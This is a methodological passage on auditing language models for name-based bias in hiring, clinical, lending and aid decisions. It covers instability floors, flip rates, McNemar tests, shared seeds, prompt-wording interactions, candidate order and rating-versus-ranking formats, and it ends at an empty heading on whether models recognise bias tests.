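The instability floor is the share of pairs of identical runs that give different answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it for their clinical agent by running sixteen invented cases ten times each, with the same patient description, and recording six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so if an agent admits a patient in three of the runs, the answers differ in 21 pairs, or 47%.

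With Claude Haiku 4.5, the main model in the study, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, a floor of 8.7% (95% interval 5.6 to 11.7%). The table compares Haiku 4.5 with two of the five other models.

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to intensive care | 2.2% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 33.1% | 0% |
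| Classify as highly urgent | 7.6% | 43.9% | 0% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 22.1% | 3.5% |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 17.9% | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| All six | 8.7% | 21.5% | 2.5% |

The overall floors for the remaining models were 6.7% for Claude Sonnet, 9.5% for Mistral 7B and 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. Neither size nor developer explains the differences. Qwen3 4B has the lowest floor and Phi-3 Mini the highest, yet they are the two smallest models whose size is known. Each model ran at its default settings, which may account for some of the differences. A researcher can't assume that a floor measured for one decision by one model applies to another model, or to another decision by the same model.

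The variation is concentrated in a few close calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. Its answers were least stable on controlled substances, the only decision for which the prompt gave no criteria, so the vague question may explain some of the disagreement. With sixteen cases, the figures for single decisions are imprecise, and the 95% interval for controlled substances runs from 6.4% to 29.6%.

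Bellibatlu and colleagues mention a medical audit by Omar and colleagues (2025) that ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. This doesn't rule out high run-to-run variation, because a model could change its decision about many individual patients and still have a stable average if the changes in each direction balanced out.

They also tested two ways of lowering the floor. At temperature 0, it fell to zero for three of the four models they ran on their own computer, and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. On a commercial service, GPT-OSS-20B's answers still differed in 22 of 960 pairs (2.3%) at temperature 0. The service reported 48 different system configurations over the 400 requests, so the setup was not always the same.

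The other method was majority voting. The researchers divided the ten runs into two sets of five, took the majority decision in each set, and checked whether the two majorities agreed. Averaged over every possible division, voting lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18 to 64%). For the models the researchers ran on their own computer, the reduction ranged from 8 to 47%.

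Taking the majority answer from several runs helps little when a model is almost evenly split between yes and no. If the model answers yes 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but two five-run majorities disagree only 1.7% of the time. If it answers yes 60% of the time, using majorities reduces disagreement only from 48% to 43%, and at 50% it doesn't reduce disagreement at all.

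Voting also distorts the effect of a name. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 become 0.50 and 0.68, so a gap of 10 points grows to 18. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 become 0.001 and 0.009, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to less than 1. The results of an audit that uses voting therefore apply to systems that also vote, not to systems that answer once.

### What a flip rate can show

Audits often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes with the name. Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out exactly how it relates to the floor. Take one case with a yes-or-no answer, and let *p₁* and *p₂* be the probabilities of a yes under the first and second name. If the runs are independent, the answers differ when the first is yes and the second is no, or the reverse:

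*flip rate = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂*

Two runs under the first name differ with probability 2*p₁*(1 − *p₁*), and two runs under the second with probability 2*p₂*(1 − *p₂*). The average of these two floors is

*average floor = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂*, which is the square of *p₂ − p₁*. Writing δ for that change in probability gives

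*expected flip rate = average floor + δ²*

Because the difference between the two probabilities is squared, small and moderate effects barely raise the flip rate. Suppose the probability of an interview is 0.50 under one name and 0.60 under the other in every case, a large effect by the standards of hiring audits. The floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the expected flip rate is 50%, so the 10-point effect adds only one point. In 1,000 cases, the researcher would expect 500 flips instead of 490, but chance alone typically moves that count by about 16. Even if the floor were known exactly, it would take about 10,000 cases for the extra point to equal two standard errors.

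A flip rate at or below the floor therefore does not show that a model is fair. A high flip rate does not show bias either, since a model that decided every case by coin toss would change its answer in about half of them, whatever the names. Even a flip rate clearly above the floor shows only that changing the name affects the answers, because swapping two names from the same group might have had the same effect.

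Researchers need to measure the floor, the rate at which answers differ between repeated runs of the same prompt, under both names. Suppose they measure it only under the first name, where the probability of a yes is 0.60, and the second name raises that probability to 0.70. The floor is then 48%, but the expected flip rate between the two names is 46%. The name has a real effect, yet the answers appear to change less often than they would by chance.

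### Testing the direction of flips

In the example with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, the researcher can recover the true effect by counting flips in each direction. The probability that only the second name gets a yes is 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.30, and the probability that only the first does is 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20. Out of 1,000 cases, about 300 flips favour the second name and 200 favour the first. The difference of 100, divided by the 1,000 cases, gives the true effect of 10 percentage points.

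McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used in their hiring audit, checks whether such a split could be due to chance. It works however noisy the model is, because each flip is equally likely to go either way if the name makes no difference. The exact version calculates the probability that chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For large counts, it is simpler to square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum. For a split of 300 to 200, this gives 100² ÷ 500 = 20, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 0.05 level. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 100,000 times.

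This test needs only one run per name in each case and no estimate of the floor, but it can miss effects that run in opposite directions in different cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated studies using probabilities based on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. When the second description raised the probability of a yes by up to 10 points in every case, the test detected the effect in 15% of studies with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test was significant in only 5% of studies with 300 cases, no more than the usual false-positive rate.

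A model might favour women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. A researcher who expects this pattern can test the two kinds of job separately. Otherwise, detecting it means running each case several times under each name to estimate the effect in each case.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten runs of the same case don't count as ten independent cases, because a model that favours one name in one run will tend to favour it in the others.

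### Using the same seed for both names

The random draws come from a formula that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, called the seed. With the same seed, the same prompt and identical computing conditions, a model gives the same answer even at a high temperature. A researcher can use the same seed for both names so that they get the same random draws.

Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1 for both names and answers yes if the number is below the probability of a yes. With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, a draw below 0.50 gives both names a yes, a draw above 0.60 gives both a no, and a draw in between gives only the second name a yes. In 1,000 cases, there would be about 100 flips in one direction and none in the other, instead of the 300 and 200 expected from independent runs. The estimated effect is still 10 points, but its standard error falls from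 2.2 points to 0.9. Independent runs would need more than five times as many cases to match that precision.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, proved this result for choices between two one-token answers. It holds if the sampling method is consistent, meaning that a token that wins a draw would still have won if its probability had been higher. They compared different models on the same questions and found that shared randomness reduced the number of answers needed by up to 75%. The reduction was largest for similar models and disappeared for very different ones. A name study sends two nearly identical prompts to the same model, which should help. But if the model writes a paragraph before its verdict, the two texts may diverge early, and the same seed then does less to keep the verdicts alike.

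When both names are run with the same seed, it is misleading to compare the flip rate with a floor measured between runs with different seeds. In the example, the flip rate is 10% and the floor is 49%, so a researcher might conclude that the name stabilises the answers. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also compares patients across different seeds when it uses the floor as a baseline.

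Many services don't offer full control over the seed. Young and Matthews audited Claude Haiku 4.5 through Google's Vertex service, which doesn't accept one. Their preliminary check also showed that the service running another model, Beam, ignored the seed. For most of the other hosted models, they chose a single provider and set requests to fail if it didn't support the seed. Even a service that uses the seed may not reproduce an answer exactly, because changes in batch size can shift the probabilities.

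The simplest way to check whether a service uses the seed is to send the same prompt with the same seed twice. Young and Matthews instead compared flip rates between patients on the same seed and on different seeds, since a working seed should make the same-seed rate lower. If the service ignores the seed, the comparison between patients isn't biased, but the researcher loses the extra precision of a shared seed and has to plan for independent runs.

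Each case should also have its own seed, shared by all the names. If every case uses seed 0, the same random numbers may be used to sample answers in many cases, and the resulting errors will not average out.

Researchers don't need to sample answers if the answer is a single token and the service reports token probabilities. They can instead subtract the probability of a yes under one name from the probability under the other, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note. This removes the noise from random sampling, but not the small shifts caused by batching.

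### Dividing a budget between runs, cases and names

A researcher who can collect only a fixed number of answers has to decide whether to use them for repeated runs, more cases or more names. The standard-error formula near the start gives a rough guide. Adding a case reduces run-to-run noise as much as repeating a run does, and it also reduces the uncertainty from differences between cases. Neither adding cases nor repeating runs reduces the variation between names.

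The table applies the formula to the same invented figures as before, leaving out prompt wording. Every design uses 4,000 answers per group.

| Names per group | Cases | Names per group tried in each case | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 1 | 0.8 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.7 points |

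Replacing repeated runs with new cases barely helps here, but using forty names cuts the standard error by more than half at no extra cost. The last design gives each case only four names per group and rotates through the forty, so each name appears equally often. If a model hardly distinguishes between names within a group, as Vohra and Ravikiran found, most of the benefit comes from new cases.

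Repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of cases. Young and Matthews had up to 60 pairs of answers per comparison in their first study, but these came from only six cases. A short list of cases limits how low the p-value can go, just as a short list of names does. If the test randomly reverses the direction of each case's effect, six cases allow only 64 combinations, and the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.031. That is too high to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons, however many runs each case has. Their second study added 50 cases written by a clinician.

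A researcher who wants to report a flip rate still needs repeated runs under both names to measure the floor, and anyone who claims that a name changed the decision in a particular case needs many runs of that case. Measuring the floor on a subset of cases saves money, but the subset shouldn't be tiny. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated a floor of 13.6% from four cases, and two of the six decisions appeared never to change. With sixteen cases, the estimate fell to 8.7% and all six decisions changed at least occasionally.

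## Prompt wording and the position of candidates

Rewording a prompt can change how a model answers about everyone, but it casts doubt on a finding of bias only if it changes the gap between groups.

Suppose a model approves 60% of loan files with White names and 55% of the same files with Black names. A stricter instruction lowers the rates to 40% and 35%. The average falls by 20 points, but the gap is still 5 points. Another instruction produces rates of 56% and 59%. The average is still the original 57.5%, but the gap has reversed.

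### Testing for a change in the gap

Statisticians call such a change an interaction between group and wording:

*interaction = (White − Black under the new wording) − (White − Black under the old wording)*

In the example, the interaction is 0 for the stricter instruction and −8 points for the other one.

To show that wording changes the gap, a researcher needs to estimate the difference between the gaps under the two wordings, with its own confidence interval. Finding a significant gap under one wording and a nonsignificant gap under the other isn't enough. If each gap has a standard error of 1.8 points, a gap of 4 points is significant and a gap of 3 points is not, yet the two differ by only 1 point, with a standard error of about 2.5.

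Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, come close to this mistake. They asked older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whether to hire a candidate, and in some prompts also asked for a reason. Asking for a reason lowered the likelihood of hiring by 15 to 40%, a large change in the average answer. To test whether it also reduced bias, they compared scores based on p-values. But a p-value depends on the number of answers, how much they vary and the size of the gender gap, so a higher p-value doesn't show that the gap shrank.

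The result can also depend on whether the researcher compares differences or ratios. If a model hires 60% of women and 50% of men, and a new wording cuts both rates by 40%, the rates become 36% and 30%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but women are still 1.2 times as likely as men to be hired. The researcher should therefore choose the measure in advance.

If a researcher splits a fixed number of answers between two wordings, the standard error of the interaction between wording and name is about twice that of the overall name gap, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the gap takes four times as many answers. Using the same names and cases under both wordings helps, because any effect of a particular name that is the same under both then cancels out.

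In the salary audit by Keita and colleagues, prompt wording affected the average salary estimate and the gender gap differently. They told models to act either as a regular recruiter or as a senior human-resources expert with training in fairness. The choice of role changed the average estimate by 3.6 to 9.4% in four of five models. It significantly changed the gap between male and female versions of a résumé in nine of fifteen comparisons, by $250 to $1,004, narrowing it in seven and widening it in two. These changes are small relative to a salary, but they are not always small relative to the gap itself. For example, when DeepSeek had instructions to consider only the name and pronouns, the gap was $3,685 in the regular recruiter role and $2,675 in the senior role.

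Another change, telling the models to consider only the name instead of the whole profile, had a larger effect. It widened the gap in eight of ten combinations of model and role. For Mistral as a regular recruiter, the gap grew from $2,088 to $4,846. But this instruction is more than a paraphrase, because it directs attention to the name.

### What happens when researchers vary the prompt

Early hiring audits reached different conclusions about wording. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) had five models write emails accepting or rejecting applicants. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rates. White men did better than average in two models, and Black women in three. According to Keita and colleagues, the study used 820 prompt templates, and acceptance rates varied between them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias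 in Pain Management?* calls its pattern of results prompt-sensitive and idiosyncratic, but cites an audit by Salinas and colleagues in which Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 templates.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* also found a stable pattern. GPT-3.5 gave women and minorities moderately higher scores, even when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out a step in which the model summarised the candidate, or told it to follow American anti-discrimination guidelines. They ran these checks on only one model, and the size of a gap may still change even if its direction doesn't.

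Later work varied the prompt more systematically, but mostly in tests without names. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) changed the task instructions, worked examples and requests to avoid bias. The ranking of models by measured bias changed with the prompt.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models associated with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an explicit instruction. For instance, they asked for the "word" that comes to mind in one prompt and the "gendered pronoun" in another. They measured the change in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The change averaged about 0.5 for most models, meaning that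 about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually changed the probabilities more than adding an instruction did, but not in Llama 3.1.

Much of this is a change in the average answer. Prompts that looked more like a gender test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, which could happen even if the difference between the answers for a moustache and for long hair stayed the same. Asking for a pronoun instead of a word also changes the question. Their replication of two published gender-bias tests is more directly relevant, because making gender more prominent in the prompts changed the bias scores and sometimes reversed them.

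Paraphrases have smaller effects. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. Each question was asked in five equivalent ways at temperature 0. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype, the five answers were not all the same.

In a subset of 320 combinations, more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be run-to-run noise. Answers were inconsistent 10.5% of the time across three wordings and 6.3% of the time across three runs of an identical prompt. The difference of about 4 points has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 7.5.

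Even so, the share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied across the five wordings by 5 points for the most stable model and 14 for the least stable. The models' ranking changed little. This study measured agreement with stereotypes, not a gap between names, so it doesn't show how much wording would change a difference between groups. For hiring decisions, Keita and colleagues cite a Dutch benchmark by Burema and colleagues (2026) as evidence that results depend on wording.

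Gan and colleagues also tested how best to use a fixed number of answers. They used 360 of their 401 prompt templates, in 18 conditions that varied the task, the model's role, the perspective and the tone. They repeatedly drew 200 answers per model and compared the resulting bias score with the average over all 360 templates.

| Conditions covered by the 200 answers | Average error in the bias score |
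|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 points |
| 4 | 6.3 points |
| 9 | 3.8 points |
| 18 | 1.9 points |

Choosing 200 combinations of template and statement at random did about as well as deliberately covering all 18 conditions. The conditions differed much more than paraphrases do, so an audit with a single wording would probably have an error smaller than 10.6 points. But the method is easy to apply to names. A researcher can draw a random wording for each case and use it for every name in that case. The estimated gap then reflects many wordings without requiring more queries.

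Some changes in wording deserve study in their own right. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, rewrote job advertisements and stated each candidate's race or gender as a label. Six small models gave non-White candidates lower scores when an advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". If that result holds, averaging across wordings would hide an effect that an employer would want to know about.

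Their main comparison for gender is harder to interpret because the occupation changed along with the wording. Advertisements with competitive language had titles like Regional Director, while those with cooperative language had titles like Patient Care Coordinator. The race experiment kept the job title the same. The researchers used Mann–Whitney tests in both experiments, which compare two sets of scores at a time and can't by themselves show that a gap differs between two kinds of advertisement.

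### A false effect of wording

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported an interaction between prompt wording and race that didn't exist. In one part of their audit, five models rated job applications from 1 to 5 under the original instruction and two paraphrases. Black and White names received almost the same ratings under the original, but Black names seemed to receive much lower ratings under both paraphrases.

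| Instruction | Black names | White names | Gap | Gap expected from the applications alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| First paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second paraphrase | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First paraphrase, corrected schedule | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second paraphrase, corrected schedule | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

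The last column explains the result. With the original instruction, every application appeared under every name. To save money, the researchers tested the paraphrases on a smaller set of combinations, in which Black names happened to appear on weaker applications. Under the original instruction, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with White names averaged 3.39.

The cause was a scheduling error. The schedule gave each of the 12 applications a fixed set of the 40 full names. Because the numbers in the schedule had a common factor, each application received only names at regular intervals in the list.

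A simple schedule shows how this can happen. Suppose a program goes through both lists in step, starting each again when it runs out, and stops after 120 prompts. Both 12 and 40 are divisible by 4, so application 1 receives name 1, then 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on, but never name 2, 3 or 4. If the races alternate in the list, each application ends up with names of one race:

| Applications | Names they receive | Race, if the list alternates |
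|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 1, 5, 9, … 37 | White |
| 2, 6, 10 | 2, 6, 10, … 38 | Black |
| 3, 7, 11 | 3, 7, 11, … 39 | Hispanic |
| 4, 8, 12 | 4, 8, 12, … 40 | Asian |

Every name appears three times and every application ten times, so checking those totals would not reveal a problem. The researcher has to count how often each group appears with each application.

The regression did not reliably correct the error either. For the first paraphrase, it estimated the effect of a Black name at −0.32 (95% interval −0.42 to −0.22), which matches the raw gap in standard deviations. For the second, the raw gap was just as large but the estimate was +0.01, presumably because that fit did adjust for differences between applications.

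When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the interactions were −0.01 (−0.07 to +0.06) and −0.02 (−0.08 to +0.04). They then repeated the test with a schedule that gave each application the same number of names from every group, and again found almost no interaction.

This rules out a large effect for these two paraphrases, but not one large enough to reverse the gap between Black and White names. Under the original instruction, the models rated Black names about 0.04 standard deviations higher than White ones, and an interaction of −0.07 would reverse that.

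### The order of candidates

When a prompt contains several candidates, their order can affect the choice. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models, many of them from 2024 and early 2025, to choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and each pair was presented twice, with the names swapped the second time. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. The preference for the first candidate was significant in 21 models, and the other model preferred the second.

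Rozado's test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the shares for the first and second candidates as two independent samples, although each determines the other. This makes the test statistic about 1.4 times too large. The overall result is far too clear for this to matter, but a borderline result for a single model might not remain significant after correction.

Even a label can affect which candidate a model chooses. Rozado replaced all the men's names with "Candidate A" and all the women's with "Candidate B", and the models chose A 52.3% of the time. Since the CVs no longer revealed gender, this could easily have been mistaken for a preference for something in the men's CVs. When he alternated the labels between men and women, the difference between men and women disappeared.

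A second study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), covered other decisions, such as loans, university admissions and layoffs. Twenty models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time when being chosen was desirable, but the effect was much weaker or absent when it was undesirable. A model that tended to name the first person it read about would have picked that person for layoffs too.

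Position becomes a confound if one group comes first more often. For example, an employer's software might list applicants alphabetically and so favour groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet. Researchers can avoid this by counterbalancing, which means putting each group in each position equally often. With two candidates, they run both orders.

Counterbalancing prevents position from creating a false gap between groups, but position can still hide a real one. A model that always chooses the first candidate will choose women in exactly half of the balanced pairs, even if it would favour men in a task where order did not matter. Researchers should therefore report the effect of position alongside the difference between groups.

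Four candidates can appear in 24 orders, but four are enough to balance position. A Latin square is a grid in which each group appears once in every row and once in every column. If the rows are prompts and the columns are positions, each group takes each position once. A Graeco-Latin square balances a second factor as well. Vohra and Ravikiran used such squares to balance race, position and the quality of the application. In this example, 1 is the strongest application and 4 the weakest:

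| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Over the four prompts, each race appears once in every position and once at every quality level, and each quality level appears once in every position. The square doesn't balance which candidates are next to each other, so if neighbours might matter, the researcher can use several different squares.

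With this design, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first-listed candidate ranked 0.11 places higher out of four (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest of their twelve demographic effects on the same rankings. But the interval for the difference between the two runs from −0.167 to +0.057, so the data don't establish that position mattered more than demographics. The interval is lopsided because the demographic figure is the largest of twelve estimates. Resampling adds noise, which tends to raise the maximum and so lower the estimated difference.

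The position effect Vohra and Ravikiran found looks small compared with the one in Rozado's hiring study, though the two studies use different scales. Rozado's models had to choose between closely matched CVs, so an arbitrary preference could easily decide the choice. Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models, allowed ties, and included applications of clearly different quality in each ranking.

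## Rating, ranking and tests the model can recognise

A researcher can ask a model to score candidates one at a time or to compare several in the same prompt, and the two methods sometimes give different results. According to Rozado, models that favoured women's CVs in pairwise choices rated men and women almost equally when they assessed each CV separately. Lukk built *FairFund-Bench* to test whether these format differences explain why published audits contradict one another.

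### The aid benchmark

The benchmark consists of 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand and gave each one names from eight combinations of race and gender. He chose 40 full names because survey respondents had judged people with those names to be about equally competent and hard-working. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated the priority of a single request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, and divided $10,000 among several requests.

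In the ranking and money-dividing tasks, each prompt was either transparent or disguised. The four requests in a transparent prompt about race were identical except for the names, while a disguised prompt also gave each name a different story. A Graeco-Latin square balanced race, story and position.

The table shows how each group fared compared with White claimants, with 95% intervals. A negative number means lower priority.

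| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Lukk concludes that the format of an audit changes the direction of bias, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker than this suggests. Asian claimants are the only group for which the rating and ranking intervals both exclude zero, and their rating advantage has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence in a study that makes six such comparisons. The effects are also small. A ranking penalty of 0.067 places is what would result from swapping an Asian and a White claimant in adjacent places in one ranking out of thirty.

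Models divided money very differently in transparent and disguised prompts. In transparent prompts where only race varied, the median model gave each of the four claimants $2,500 every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of these prompts. In disguised prompts about race, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time. The average gap by race was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones, while the gap by gender was $25 in transparent prompts and $102 in disguised ones.

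These figures probably exaggerate how much bias the disguise revealed. Lukk took the absolute size of each model's gap before averaging, so gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. Chance alone would therefore keep the average above zero unless every model always split the money equally. Suppose the difference between two claimants' amounts in the same disguised prompt has a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race. Each model received 120 disguised prompts, so its average difference would have a standard error of about $90, and the average absolute gap across models would be about $73 even with no racial bias.

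The $1,000 is hypothetical, so this doesn't show how much of the $121 is noise. But the rankings, where the direction of the gap is known, also suggest that disguise has a smaller effect. Using the benchmark's published data, Vohra and Ravikiran calculate that Asian claimants ranked 0.050 places lower than White claimants in transparent prompts and 0.075 places lower in disguised ones.

The stated cause of need had a much larger effect than names did. In one set of rent appeals, the claimant had lost work because they had no car. In different versions, the car had been in an accident, had broken down after the claimant put off a repair, or had crashed when the claimant was drunk. On average, models gave $469 more to people whose need had an external cause than to people who had made a poor choice. They gave people who had made a poor choice $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such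 as drink-driving. If a person with a stigmatised cause had sought help, the amount rose by $795.

That last figure depends heavily on Grok 4.20, which added $3,508, while the other thirteen models added about $590 on average. In a subset of disguised prompts, telling models to consider who was "most deserving of support" also raised the median gap between external causes and poor choices from $165 to $381. Still, the order of the causes was nearly the same in every model and task. Many people would consider the cause of need relevant to a decision about aid, so a gap between causes does not measure bias in the same sense as a gap between names.

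### The attempted replication

Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They used the 40 names from the aid benchmark with twelve cases in each field, and sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four cases at a time. The ranking prompt allowed ties, which the aid benchmark did not.

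Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose one primary test, which was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants differed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. This gives no sign of a reversal, but they acknowledge that the interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the published size.

The test also concerned the wrong group for a strict replication, because Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but none for Black claimants. The replication made the same comparison for Asian, Hispanic and female applicants in all three fields and found no significant differences there either. But the widest of the twelve intervals spans 0.60 standard deviations, which is wide enough to hide a substantial reversal.

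The researchers planned 36 contrasts, covering four groups, three fields and three formats. None was significant after a multiple-testing correction, but this doesn't mean that all 36 effects were zero. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074; uncorrected p roughly 0.003), each about half the advantage in the aid benchmark. A small advantage for Black names in these two fields is quite plausible, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the numbers can be read this way. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points.

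They then used equivalence tests to check whether the effects were smaller than the published ones. For hiring ratings, the test ruled out an advantage above 0.084 points, just under the 0.090 points that Black claimants gained in the aid benchmark. The intervals for lending and triage also lie below 0.090.

The ranking estimate from the first 150 sets of job applications was too imprecise, so the researchers added 600 more after seeing the result, and they disclose this. With all 750 sets, Black applicants ranked 0.008 places higher than White applicants (−0.044 to +0.060), and the test excluded a gap of more than 0.052 places in either direction. The margin was 0.067 places, the penalty that the earlier study found for Asian claimants in the aid benchmark. But the new estimate is for Black applicants, so it doesn't exclude a penalty of that size for Asian applicants, even in hiring.

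The ranking tests were even weaker in lending and triage. In lending, the smallest difference they had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.132 places, about twice the published penalty of 0.067. In triage it was 0.232 places, about three and a half times the penalty. Models could penalise a group by 0.067 places in either field and the study would probably miss it.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave some of the original aid appeals to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower than White claimants (interval −0.173 to +0.044), almost exactly the published figure. Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher (interval −0.133 to +0.544). The researchers conjecture that something about the aid appeals produces the reversal. The conjecture has little support yet, because the intervals are too wide to show that the models treat names differently in aid and in hiring.

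### What ties mean

In Vohra and Ravikiran's placebo sets, models tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. This weakens Lukk's argument that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, which he based on models rarely splitting money equally between appeals that differed only in the cause of need. The cause of need is relevant to the decision and a hobby usually isn't, so the hobby is the better comparison. The ties suggest that models treat candidates as equal when nothing relevant distinguishes them, although the two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

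The aid benchmark's ranking prompt did not offer ties, but models gave them in 6.8% of the transparent prompts about race and 0.06% of the disguised ones. Lukk excluded these answers as invalid. Including them reduced the Asian penalty only from 0.067 to 0.065 places.

In other audits, forbidding ties changes the conclusion. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. A section on community activities and interests, rather than a name, suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models had to choose between two résumés, the selection rate for minority backgrounds was 0.39 times the Anglo rate, which corresponds to choosing the minority candidate about 28% of the time. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models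 tied at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

Chen and Xiao conclude that forced choice created the disparity, partly because the models strongly preferred the first résumé. If each pair appears in both orders, that preference would push the ratio towards 1, so position cannot be the whole explanation. The disappearance of the gap doesn't show whether the models preferred some of the activities described or had a weak preference between backgrounds that affected the answer only when they had to choose.

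Forced choices can't show how strong a preference is. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that they do not reveal how often a judge would have declared a tie. If a model chooses White candidates 60% of the time and Black candidates 40%, it might have a preference in every pair, or it might consider 90% of the pairs equal and split the rest 60 to 40.

Tied scores can also hide real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests a model that judges written answers either by scoring each one separately or by comparing them directly. Separate scoring produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison produced ties in 3.9% and led to better choices.

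Whether a model treats equally qualified candidates as tied also depends on how similar their résumés are. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording, and let them choose neither. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 99% of pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, but Gemma 3 12B did so in only 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. An audit that uses identical résumés may therefore make a model look more even-handed than it would be with ordinary applications.

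A model can also declare a tie because it misses a difference between the candidates. Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in 96% of the equally qualified pairs, but when one candidate had a single extra qualification, it chose that person only about half the time, and nearly all its mistakes were refusals to choose. When Castleman and colleagues required a choice between equally qualified candidates, several models selected White men least often, while GPT-5 selected the groups at almost equal rates.

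The right format depends on the decision under study. If an employer's system lets a model pass tied candidates to a recruiter, the audit should allow ties and report how often they occur. If the system must fill one interview slot, the model has to break ties, and a consistent group difference in those choices affects applicants even if the preference is weak.

### Whether models recognise a bias test

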